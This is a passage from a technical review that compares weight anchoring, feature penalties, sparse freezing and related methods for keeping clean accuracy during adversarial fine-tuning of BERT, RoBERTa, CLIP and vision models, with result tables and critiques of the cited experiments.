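Dong and colleagues applied no ordinary weight decay to the pretrained layers, with or without an anchor. Their comparison therefore isolates the penalty's effect better than the ResNet experiments in which L2-SP replaced weight decay, since that replacement also removed a pull towards zero.

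The tables give accuracy in percent. The robust accuracies come from 1,000 random test examples per dataset.

| Fine-tuning on IMDB | BERT, clean | BERT, Genetic | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, Genetic | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 94.9 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Adversarial, no anchor | 74.6 or 78.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| With pretrained weight decay | 76.6 | 73.9 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 69.3 | 64.4 |
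| With Mixout | 77.8 | 75.4 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 70.6 | 63.9 |
| With RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.3 |

| Fine-tuning on SNLI | BERT, clean | BERT, Genetic | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, Genetic | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 40.1 | 19.4 | 91.3 | 43.4 | 20.4 |
| Adversarial, no anchor | 79.4 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| With pretrained weight decay | 78.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 78.9 |
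| With Mixout | 79.3 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| With RIFT | 80.5 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 87.9 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

### What the penalty and Mixout changed

Adversarial fine-tuning without an anchor lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy by 14.8 points on IMDB and 4.2 on SNLI, and BERT's by 9.8 points on SNLI. This left a lot of room for an anchor to improve clean accuracy, at least on IMDB.

The weight penalty recovered almost none of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial fine-tuning. On SNLI, it slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. BERT's clean accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.4%, and its accuracy under the Genetic attack fell from 75.7% to 75.2%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 1.2 points on clean text, 1.4 under Genetic and 1.0 under PWWS. On IMDB, the penalty raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy by 0.6 points, about 4% of the loss from adversarial fine-tuning. BERT's robust accuracy on IMDB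 fell from 74.8% to 73.9% under Genetic but rose from 68.3% to 69.1% under PWWS, and RoBERTa's also fell under Genetic and rose under PWWS.

Many of these changes are too small to mean much individually. Dong and colleagues report a spread for the robust accuracies, usually between 0.3 and 1.4 points, but they don't state how many runs it covers, and they report no spread for the clean accuracies. Using a sample of 1,000 examples adds an error of about 1.4 points either way for an accuracy near 75%, though the error in a comparison is smaller if every method faced the same examples. The half-point loss under Genetic on SNLI with BERT could easily be noise, but accuracy under Genetic fell in all four comparisons, which is harder to dismiss.

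In the quadratic example, a moderate penalty raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness somewhat, and only a strong penalty lowered both. The SNLI results look like the effect of a strong penalty. They would also fit a task whose clean optimum lies further from the checkpoint than the adversarial optimum, so that any pull back toward the checkpoint is harmful. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because results are reported for only one value of λ per dataset.

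Mixout did slightly better than the penalty. It left clean accuracy on SNLI practically unchanged and lowered it by 1.1 points for RoBERTa on IMDB. Under attack, it matched the unanchored model or beat it by at most 0.7 points in every comparison. Based on the quadratic example, we would expect Mixout to lose more robustness than a penalty at the same distance from the checkpoint. These results don't support that prediction, but they don't refute it either, because the two methods may have ended up at different distances.

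### Two clean accuracies for one model

The paper reports two clean accuracies for unanchored BERT on IMDB, and whether the penalty helped depends on which is right. An appendix table gives 74.6%, while the table that varies the strength α of the RIFT term gives 78.1% at α = 0. Setting α = 0 removes the RIFT term, so both figures should be for the same model, and the robust accuracies of 74.8% and 68.3% are identical in both tables.

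The weight penalty and Mixout improve clean accuracy over a baseline of 74.6% but reduce it relative to a baseline of 78.1%. The weight penalty gains 2.0 points over the lower baseline and loses 1.5 against the higher one, while Mixout gains 3.2 and loses 0.3. RIFT gains 3.7 points over the lower baseline and 0.2 over the higher one.

The higher number is more likely to be correct. Dong and colleagues write that raising α from 0 to 0.1 improved clean accuracy by 0.2%, which fits a rise from 78.1% to 78.3%. The unanchored model's clean accuracy on SNLI is 79.4% in both tables, so the two labels seem to refer to the same training run or runs for that dataset.

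The lower clean accuracy, 74.6%, is also hard to reconcile with the robust accuracies, because it is below the model's 74.8% under the Genetic attack. A text normally counts as correct under attack only if the model classifies both the original and the attacked version correctly, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same examples. This could happen if the clean figure came from a different, slightly harder set of test examples, but every other adversarially trained model in the study is more accurate on clean text than under Genetic, by 1.1 to 11.4 points. With 78.1%, the gap would be 3.3 points, which is within that range.

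Developers have little reason to use the penalty, whether the correct figure is 78.1% or 74.6%. With 78.1%, the penalty lowered clean accuracy in three of the four comparisons, and by 0.8 points on average across all four. With 74.6%, it lowered clean accuracy in two and raised it in two, for an average gain of 0.1 points.

### Settings chosen for robustness

Dong and colleagues chose λ, β and the stopping point of each run for the best robustness. Their experiments show how much clean accuracy remained under those settings, and a penalty tuned for clean accuracy might have kept more.

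Still, the choice of λ is puzzling. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty, and the model without the penalty was more robust to the Genetic attack in every comparison. A search that included zero and was based on robustness to this attack should have resulted in λ = 0. Perhaps the search covered only positive values, or was based on the PWWS attack or on other examples.

Tuning RIFT for clean accuracy instead of robustness would have gained very little. On SNLI, the most robust setting, α = 0.7, gave 80.4% clean accuracy and 74.3% accuracy under PWWS. Raising α to 1.0 increased clean accuracy to 80.6% but lowered accuracy under PWWS to 73.2%. On IMDB, the best clean accuracy was only 0.1 points above that of the most robust setting. The weight penalty could respond differently to λ, however.

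A developer who wants more clean accuracy can also take the simpler option of lowering β, which gives the clean term more influence. An anchor is worth adding only if it loses less robust accuracy than this for the same clean gain. Dong and colleagues plotted clean against robust accuracy for BERT on IMDB and found that RIFT beat the other methods on both. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the weight penalty raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered accuracy under the Genetic attack by one point, and a slightly lower β might have done just as well.

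Early stopping also complicates the comparison. As the previous section described, BERT's distance from its checkpoint kept growing during adversarial fine-tuning on IMDB, so stopping early limited that distance and weakly anchored even the model trained without a penalty. A penalty might help more in a long run without early stopping.

### Did moving away from the checkpoint do the damage?

Dong and colleagues used those distance measurements to argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget useful features. They said the weights move further from their pretrained values because attacked texts differ from the ordinary text of pretraining, and because adversarial fine-tuning takes several times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning.

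Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that the movement lowered clean accuracy. When β increased, the weights moved further and clean accuracy fell as robustness rose, but the movement and the lost accuracy could both be direct effects of the stronger emphasis on robustness. If distance caused most of the loss, penalizing it should have restored much of the accuracy, but here it restored almost none. Results on images support this, since the weights move further from the checkpoint under TWINS than under plain adversarial training, yet clean accuracy is higher.

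More likely, some weight changes destroy useful features while others build robust ones, and a penalty on total distance reduces both. RIFT instead constrains the features and lets the weights move freely.

### Anchoring the features of a language model

RIFT improved both clean and robust accuracy in all four comparisons. Its largest undisputed gain was for RoBERTa on IMDB, where accuracy rose by 4.1 points on clean text, 3.2 under the Genetic attack and 3.0 under PWWS. The clean gain recovers a little over a quarter of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial fine-tuning. On SNLI, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points with BERT and 0.8 with RoBERTa, and accuracy under attack rose by 0.9 to 1.8 points. Dong and colleagues suggest that the gains are smaller on SNLI because the attacker has fewer substitutions to choose from, which leaves less room for improvement.

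RIFT is a looser constraint than a penalty on the distance between features. It passes the features of the pretrained and fine-tuned models through small learned networks before comparing them, so the fine-tuned features can differ from the pretrained ones as long as they still carry enough information to pick out the right original text from a batch.

RIFT's restriction to texts with the same label also matters. If a batch mixes labels, the method encourages the model to spread all the texts apart, which interferes with classification because texts with the same label should be close together. When Dong and colleagues removed the restriction, robust accuracy fell under both attacks, for both models and on both datasets. On SNLI, three of the four robust accuracies dropped below those of the model with no anchor. BERT's robust accuracy there under PWWS was 74.3% with the restriction, 72.1%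 without it and 72.9% with no anchor. An anchor on features can thus reduce robust accuracy if it conflicts with the new task.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the same idea improved RoBERTa by only about 0.3 points on IMDB. Dong and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to ordinary fine-tuning causing less forgetting.

### Feature penalties on image classifiers

A stricter feature penalty did not work for Liu and colleagues, who tried it on a robustly pretrained ResNet-50 before developing TWINS. They added this term to the adversarial loss:

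$$\lambda\,\|g_{\theta_0}(x')-g_\theta(x')\|_2$$

Here g(x′) is the network's feature vector for an attacked image x′, just before the output layer. The term is smallest when the fine-tuned network produces the same features as the checkpoint. The method is a version of Learning without Forgetting, a technique for preserving old abilities while a network learns a new task.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. On Caltech-256, it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues show these results only as points on a graph, so the exact changes are unavailable. As in the experiments on text, they searched over λ and reported the most robust model, so a different λ might have kept more clean accuracy. They suspect that the penalty was too strong and interfered with learning the new task. Training on images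 from the pretraining dataset alongside the new ones gave similar results.

An earlier paper, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), used a penalty of this kind to carry robustness from a robust source model to a new dataset. It found that the new model could keep the source model's robustness while coming close to the clean accuracy of an ordinary model. But the fine-tuning used only clean images, so all of the robustness came from the checkpoint and only the penalty protected it. In adversarial fine-tuning, the network can learn robustness directly from the new task, so the penalty adds less.

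The input given to the pretrained model may also matter. Liu and colleagues gave the attacked image to both the pretrained and current models. RIFT gives the pretrained model the original text and only the current model the attacked version, because attacked text may differ greatly from the pretrained model's training data. The ResNet-50 checkpoint had been trained against attacks of 4/255, half the strength used in fine-tuning, so its features for the attacked images may have been a poor target.

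*TransferBreaker* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, supports RIFT's choice of target. It penalizes the squared distance between the fine-tuned model's features for an attacked recording and the frozen base model's features for the clean one. The resulting model resisted attacks transferred from the public base model better than a model trained with its own clean features as the target. This result does not show that the penalty keeps clean accuracy.

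### Feature penalties on CLIP

Researchers have tested feature penalties more often on CLIP, where the aim is to keep the model's original abilities. The results therefore probably make anchoring look better than it would in downstream fine-tuning, where the model has to learn a new task.

Even here, a simple penalty can be expensive. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, started from a method called FARE, which needs no labels. FARE trains the image encoder so that its features for an attacked image stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean image. They then added a second penalty for clean images:

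$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2$$

As λ varied, any gain in robust accuracy came with a large loss of clean accuracy. The paper plots this trade-off as a curve but gives no table of values.

Their own method, LORE, replaces the fixed penalty with a limit for each image. The squared distance between the new and original features must be at most ρ times the squared length of the original features. With ρ = 0.1, for example, the features of a clean image may move by up to about 32% of their length. A small additional network learns a separate λ for each image and raises it when the image exceeds its limit. Because training only approximates the solution, some images may still exceed their limits.

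LORE reached higher robust accuracy than the fixed penalty at similar or higher clean accuracy. Khodabandeh and colleagues also found that learning a separate λ for each image worked much better than learning a shared one. The fixed penalty may therefore have failed because it restrained images that needed no restraint, so its failure is not evidence against feature penalties in general.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports a similar trade-off for FARE and a more favourable result for a different penalty. On average over 14 datasets, FARE had 59.45% clean accuracy and 20.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, while TeCoA, which trains CLIP to classify attacked images and has no anchor, had 51.35% and 32.17%. FARE's clean accuracy was thus 8.1 points higher, but its robust accuracy was 11.2 points lower. The two methods also differ in whether they use labels, so the anchor may not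 explain the whole difference.

The main method in the paper, which matches attacked web images with their captions, had 54.27% clean accuracy and 34.94% robust accuracy on its own. Adding a feature penalty raised these to 57.50% and 35.01%. The original CLIP had 62.03% clean accuracy, so the penalty recovered about 40% of the loss without reducing robust accuracy. Only one of the penalty's two parts is an anchor to the original CLIP, measuring the distance from its features for the attacked image. The other part measures the distance from the current model's own features for the clean image. The experiment didn't test the two parts separately, so the second could account for much of the gain.

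A similar penalty on predicted probabilities instead of features raised robust accuracy to 37.40% but lowered clean accuracy slightly, to 53.86%. With both penalties, clean accuracy was 55.84% and robust accuracy was 37.74%, so the gain in clean accuracy was about half that from the feature penalty alone.

Earlier work on PMG-AFT found no benefit from feature penalties when fine-tuning CLIP on labelled ImageNet images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* attributes its differing result to its own training on noisier web images, which could distort CLIP's features more and so leave more for a penalty to correct. If this is right, feature penalties would help less in downstream fine-tuning on a carefully labelled dataset.

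### The missing test on image classifiers

No published experiment appears to compare adversarial fine-tuning of an image classifier with and without L2-SP or EWC, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same attack. Several recent studies are similar but test something else.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned robust image classifiers to resist new kinds of attack without losing resistance to old ones. Their penalty measures how far an attack shifts the current model's class scores (the values before conversion to probabilities). On a sequence of attacks that included changes to an image's geometry and colours, the penalty improved accuracy against the worst attack on each image by 5.48 points. It doesn't compare the model with its earlier checkpoint, so it is closer to TRADES than to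 an anchor.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compares full adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary pretrained image models with methods that restrict which weights can change or how. None of the comparison methods it lists penalizes distance from the checkpoint.

EWC has been tested in adversarial training on text. *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (2024) repeatedly retrained a spam filter on a mixture of attacked and ordinary emails. Accuracy on the original emails fell slightly with plain fine-tuning but stayed almost constant with EWC, at around 99.55%. Those emails were the filter's own training set, so the result shows that EWC prevented forgetting but doesn't show whether it improved accuracy on new emails. The task also stayed the same throughout, which suits EWC better than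 switching to a new one.

The results of Dong and colleagues are weak evidence of how L2-SP would perform on images. BERT and RoBERTa had only standard pretraining, so the penalty held them near a checkpoint with little robustness to preserve. A robustly pretrained ImageNet checkpoint has more, and staying close to it might reduce robust accuracy less or even increase it. The feature penalty of Liu and colleagues failed despite robust pretraining, but it forced the network to reproduce its old features exactly, while L2-SP allows the features to change as long as the weights stay close to their pretrained values.

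## Does holding most weights fixed work better than pulling all of them back?

Freezing most of a network usually keeps less clean accuracy than full adversarial fine-tuning, but it loses little robust accuracy if the developer chooses the trainable weights well. No published experiment appears to compare freezing with L2-SP directly, so the evidence comes from comparing each with full fine-tuning. Freezing has worked better when a developer first trains the whole network adversarially and then fine-tunes a small part of it on clean images.

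Freezing is the extreme case of a distance penalty that has a separate strength for each weight:

$$\frac12\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2,\qquad \lambda_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if weight } i \text{ is trainable}\\ \infty & \text{if weight } i \text{ is frozen}\end{cases}$$

In the quadratic example, the two weights have curvatures 4 and 0.1, and each starts at a distance of 1 from the value that minimizes the adversarial loss. If only the first can move, the loss falls from 2.05 to 0.05, and the network ends at a distance of 1 from its checkpoint. An L2-SP penalty with λ of about 0.2 puts the network at about the same distance but with a loss of about 0.03. In general, the penalty does at least as well as freezing at the same distance, because the minimum of the penalized objective has the lowest adversarial loss possible at that distance. Freezing can therefore only be better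 if total distance is a poor measure of the damage, for example if clean accuracy depends on many weights keeping their exact pretrained values.

### How SAFT chooses which weights to train

Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, trains about 5% of the weights and freezes the rest. It first runs one epoch of adversarial training as a calibration phase and gives each weight a saliency score, the average size of its gradient on attacked images:

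$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta,x+\delta,y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|\right]$$

SAFT then sets a mask value m_i to 1 for the weights with the highest scores and to 0 for all others. In transformers, it considers only the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers. The mask stays the same for the rest of training, and each update multiplies the gradient by it:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,m_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}$$

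SAFT keeps each weight with m_i = 0 at its pretrained value and trains the weights with m_i = 1 without pulling them back. In the quadratic example, the starting gradients are 4 and 0.1, so SAFT would train the first weight and freeze the second.

The method depends on a small fraction of the weights having most of the gradient. In ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85.2 million weights, the top 5% had 67.7% of the total saliency during adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The share was 61.88% on CIFAR-100 and 63.59% on TinyImageNet. It was lower, at 43.15%, in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

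To test whether these weights matter, Wang and colleagues set them to zero in a fully fine-tuned ViT-B. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, whereas zeroing a random 5% of weights lowered it only to 39.48%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the weights matter for much more than robustness. But robust accuracy dropped from about half of clean accuracy to about an eighth, which suggests that robustness depends on these weights more than clean accuracy does.

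Zeroing a weight also removes whatever it contributed before adversarial fine-tuning. Resetting it to its pretrained value would better test whether the robustness comes from the changes that SAFT allows.

The choice of weights depends little on the attack. Masks computed with PGD-20, PGD-100, AutoAttack and CW-20 (a 20-step attack with a different loss) overlapped by 83% to 92%. The choice depends more on the stage of training. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the scores at epoch 10 of a SAFT run, only 55.73% of the top-scoring weights were in the original mask, so nearly half of the weights that had the largest gradients by then were frozen. They did not test updating the mask.

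### SAFT against full fine-tuning and LoRA

LoRA also freezes the pretrained weights, but it adds a trainable update to them:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

If W₀ is a 768 × 768 matrix, B is 768 × r and A is r × 768. With r = 32, B and A together contain 49,152 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W₀. Every entry of W can still change, but the changes must be combinations of 32 patterns. LoRA doesn't limit the size of these changes, so the fine-tuned weights can still end up far from the checkpoint.

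Wang and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B, the smaller ViT-S and Swin-B, all transformers pretrained on ImageNet. None resisted the attacks before adversarial fine-tuning. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20 and AutoAttack, both at 8/255. The last two rows use TRADES or MART, a loss that gives more weight to misclassified images, instead of plain adversarial training.

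| Network and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04 / 43.60 / 41.16 | 79.51 / 41.58 / 38.63 | 82.55 / 44.41 / 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09 / 42.60 / 40.53 | 75.57 / 38.50 / 34.97 | 78.13 / 41.49 / 38.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00 / 39.03 / 35.92 | 67.29 / 33.38 / 29.85 | 67.37 / 37.05 / 33.20 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 64.14 / 24.42 / 22.58 | 60.78 / 22.25 / 19.76 | 62.60 / 24.84 / 21.80 |
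| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.82 / 18.64 / 14.92 | 55.53 / 6.71 / 4.89 | 54.40 / 18.01 / 14.34 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 86.24 / 42.88 / 41.38 | 86.26 / 40.22 / 38.00 | 87.00 / 43.07 / 41.04 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, MART | 75.91 / 48.73 / 44.73 | 66.66 / 42.31 / 38.00 | 70.68 / 45.12 / 40.50 |

SAFT had lower clean accuracy than full fine-tuning in six of the seven comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. It also had lower accuracy under AutoAttack in six of the seven, though usually by less. Wang and colleagues describe the robustness gap on ViT-S and Swin-B as about 1%, but the AutoAttack gaps in their results are 2.1 and 2.7 points.

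SAFT was more robust than LoRA in every row and had higher clean accuracy in all but one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's low rank, noting that DoRA, a stronger variant with the same restriction, also did worse than SAFT. But they tried only r = 32 and used the same learning rate throughout, so poor settings, as well as the rank limit, could explain why LoRA's accuracy on TinyImageNet was only 6.71% under PGD-20.

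SAFT's peak memory use on ViT-B was 5.58 GiB, compared with 6.55 GiB for full fine-tuning, but each training step took just as long because SAFT still computes every gradient.

### Do unchanged weights preserve clean accuracy?

SAFT was motivated partly by the idea that leaving most pretrained weights unchanged might ease the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. The experiments that vary the trainable weights, all of which used ViT-B on CIFAR-10, give little support for this idea.

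| Trainable weights | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| 5% with the largest pretrained values | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| 5% with the largest gradients on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| 1% with the largest adversarial gradients | 81.51 | 43.71 |
| 3% with the largest adversarial gradients | 81.56 | 43.88 |
| 5% with the largest adversarial gradients (SAFT) | 82.55 | 44.41 |
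| 7% with the largest adversarial gradients | 82.66 | 44.71 |
| All | 85.04 | 43.60 |

Clean accuracy rose from 81.51% with 1% of the weights trainable to 85.04% with all of them trainable, the opposite of what we would expect if unchanged weights protected it. The random selection left as many weights unchanged as SAFT did, but its clean accuracy was 30 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that freezing weights makes the network less able to fit clean images, and they list lower clean accuracy among SAFT's limitations.

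The controls show that the choice of weights matters, but they probably exaggerate how much. Gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to its gradient, and all the runs used the same learning-rate schedule. Randomly chosen weights have much smaller gradients, so they may have moved too little to learn the task. The poor result from selecting weights by clean gradients is also puzzling. That selection shares 30.94% of its weights with SAFT's mask, or about 1.5% of the weights searched, while a mask of just the top 1% reached 43.71% under PGD-20. Either the shared weights include few of the highest-scoring ones, or something else made this run train badly.

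Freezing seems to do more for robustness. Full fine-tuning of ViT-B was 0.45 points less robust than SAFT under AutoAttack, a gap Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that such overfitting greatly reduces robust accuracy on test images, and that stopping early matched the gains from almost all earlier improvements to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained for 40 epochs and reported no early-stopped version of full fine-tuning. SAFT's lead might disappear if full fine-tuning were stopped early, and they did not report how much results varied across repeated runs.

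SAFT's advantage was larger on images from other sources. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same classes, SAFT had 28.20% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 27.10% for LoRA and 25.05% for full fine-tuning. Restricting the weights in either way may therefore help robustness carry over to new images. But SAFT's clean accuracy was again lower, at 70.00% compared with 72.80%.

A developer who wants more clean accuracy would do better to change the loss. Full fine-tuning with TRADES had 3.7 points more clean accuracy than SAFT with plain adversarial training, and only 0.2 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. Combining SAFT with TRADES added another 0.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.3 under AutoAttack, but these differences are small enough to be noise.

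### Freezing without adversarial training

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning a ViT-Base on five image datasets, measuring robustness with 15-step PGD at 1/255. Full fine-tuning gave a worse tradeoff than several methods that train few weights. None of the 231 models had adversarial training, which the paper leaves to future work. It therefore measures how quickly ordinary fine-tuning makes a network fragile, and gives only indirect support for freezing weights during adversarial fine-tuning.

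On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. To compare methods, the study tracked both accuracies throughout training, kept the points that no other point beat on both, and measured the area under the curve they formed. LoRA had a larger area than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets (0.14 against 0.11 on CIFAR-10, for example). Training only the last layer, which freezes the most weights, had a smaller area than full fine-tuning on all five. The location of the trainable weights therefore seems to matter, as well as their number.

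The study also offers a theoretical argument that training more weights makes a network rely on weaker, more fragile features. It considers a linear classifier that averages d weak features, and it represents fine-tuning as doubling the weights on k of them. According to its formula, 99% accuracy requires each feature to have a signal of at least

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

so full fine-tuning, with k = d, could make do with weaker features. But doubling every weight doesn't change which class a linear classifier chooses, so the required signal should be the same as before fine-tuning, 2.33/√d. The error comes from treating the original and added contributions of a feature as independent, when both depend on the same input. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer freezing.

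### Adversarial training first, clean fine-tuning second

Another approach is to freeze most of a network once it is robust and train the rest to regain clean accuracy. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* with a method called RiFT (unrelated to the RIFT of Dong and colleagues). RiFT starts with a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet and fine-tunes it on clean images from the same dataset, so the anchor is the robust model rather than the original pretrained checkpoint.

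RiFT first looks for the layer that matters least for robustness. For each layer, it searches for the weight change that most increases the adversarial loss, while limiting the change to 10% of the size of that layer's weights:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\theta^{(i)}\|\le 0.1\|\theta^{(i)}\|}\;R(\theta+\Delta\theta^{(i)})-R(\theta)$$

R is the loss on attacked images, and MRC stands for module robust criticality. Because the limit is relative to the size of the layer's weights, Zhu and colleagues proved that the score stays the same if one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve. L2-SP lacks this property. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points, while the worst change to another raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points.

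In theory, the score is an upper limit on how much fine-tuning within the 10% range can raise the adversarial loss. RiFT doesn't guarantee this limit in practice, because its fine-tuning isn't restricted to that range. It also searches for the worst change by gradient ascent on a fixed set of attacked images, which can underestimate how much the loss can rise.

RiFT then trains only the lowest-scoring layer on clean images for ten epochs. Finally, it interpolates between the adversarially trained weights and the fine-tuned ones:

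$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{AT}+\alpha\,\theta_{FT}$$

If a weight moved from 0.5 to 0.7, then α = 0.8 sets it to 0.66. Zhu and colleagues try values of α in steps of 0.05. Among those that leave robust accuracy no more than 0.1 points below the original, they choose the one with the highest clean accuracy. The best α was generally between 0.6 and 0.9. Small values sometimes improved both accuracies, and robust accuracy rose by about 0.3 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

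The table shows clean accuracy before and after RiFT, averaged over three seeds.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.46 → 83.44 | 57.10 → 58.74 | 49.10 → 50.61 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.23 → 85.41 | 58.67 → 60.88 | 50.96 → 52.54 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41 → 87.89 | 62.35 → 64.56 | 52.78 → 55.31 |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.5 points, while accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 changed by −0.02 to +0.10. Robust accuracy stayed stable partly because the selection rule rejects any α that lowers it by more than 0.1 points. The algorithm also uses test accuracy to choose both the fine-tuned weights and α, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new images. This alone probably doesn't explain a gain of two points in all three seeds.

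The gain in clean accuracy seems to come from the extra clean training, not from freezing the other layers. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of the ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy reached 83.56%, slightly above RiFT's 83.44%, but robust accuracy fell to 52.66%, compared with 53.65% for RiFT. Fine-tuning the most critical layer gave 83.36% clean accuracy and 52.48% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy rose by about two points in each case, and RiFT's choice of which layers to freeze prevented a loss of about one point of robust accuracy.

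Even that comparison may be biased toward RiFT. RiFT's figures match its results after interpolation, while the alternatives lost more robustness than the interpolation rule allows, so they were apparently not interpolated. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a critical layer could also improve both accuracies.

Choosing several layers is harder than choosing one. Fine-tuning the two lowest-scoring layers together lowered robust accuracy to 52.47% and didn't improve clean accuracy. The scores measure one layer at a time, so they don't show when two individually harmless changes do harm together.

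RiFT's benefit also depends on the earlier training. It added only 0.33 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 on CIFAR-100 to networks trained with TRADES, but 1.45 and 2.80 points to networks that Zhu and colleagues trained with SCORE combined with TRADES. TRADES already trains on clean images, which may leave less accuracy to regain, but this can't fully explain the small gains, because the SCORE networks used TRADES too.

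### Gen-AF and the case for small changes

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar procedure to a new downstream task. Its method, Gen-AF, first fine-tunes the whole network adversarially, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the pretrained layers and 0.005 for the new classifier. An added loss term keeps the similarities between images about the same whether or not the images are attacked. It then freezes the 80% of layers that matter most for robustness and trains the rest on clean images.

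A ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels and fine-tuned on STL10, another ten-class dataset, reached 77.84% clean accuracy after the first stage and 82.14% after both. Its robust accuracy rose from 75.92% to 77.49%. The low learning rate was also important, since raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 for the pretrained layers reduced clean accuracy after the first stage from 77.84% to 56.09%, and robust accuracy by almost as much. These results are some of the best evidence that staying close to a checkpoint can help both accuracies, though too high a learning rate can also harm training for reasons unrelated to distance from the checkpoint.

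Gen-AF's high robust accuracies are not comparable with the PGD figures for SAFT or RiFT because they were measured against a much weaker attacker. This attacker builds a single perturbation from the public pretrained network and adds it to every image, without access to the fine-tuned model, whereas PGD is run on the final model. Such an attack can fail just because fine-tuning has changed the network. A version fine-tuned with TRADES on the same task had 67.37% accuracy both with and without the attack.

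Two older experiments suggest that freezing robust layers isn't enough if the remaining layers can change freely. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* resets the last layers of a robust network to random weights and trains them on clean images. Robustness under PGD-20 survived when this was done to only a few layers, but dropped suddenly when it was done to more. *Feature Purification* (2020) reports 0% robust accuracy for a ResNet-34 after the same kind of retraining, even though the earlier layers kept their robust weights. RiFT and Gen-AF instead start the second stage from robust weights in every layer, and RiFT makes only small changes to one layer. Part of their success may therefore come from how little the trainable layers move, which a distance penalty is also meant to limit.

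## Why give clean and adversarial inputs separate normalization statistics?

Anchoring or freezing the weights doesn't stop the statistics in the BN layers from shifting when the network trains on attacked images. Dual BN, also called mixture BN, deals with this by replacing each BN layer with two, one for clean images and one for attacked images. All other weights are shared. The trained network is about as accurate as an ordinary one when it uses the clean layers, and about as robust as an adversarially trained one when it uses the adversarial layers. Neither set of layers provides both accuracy and robustness. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned.

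### The trouble with a single layer

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, argued that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions, or domains. Attacked images produce noisier activations inside a network, and earlier researchers had built classifiers that could tell the two kinds apart. If half of a batch is clean and half is attacked, a single BN layer computes one mean and one variance for the mixture:

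$$\mu=\frac{\mu_c+\mu_a}{2},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_a^2}{2}+\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_a)^2}{4}$$

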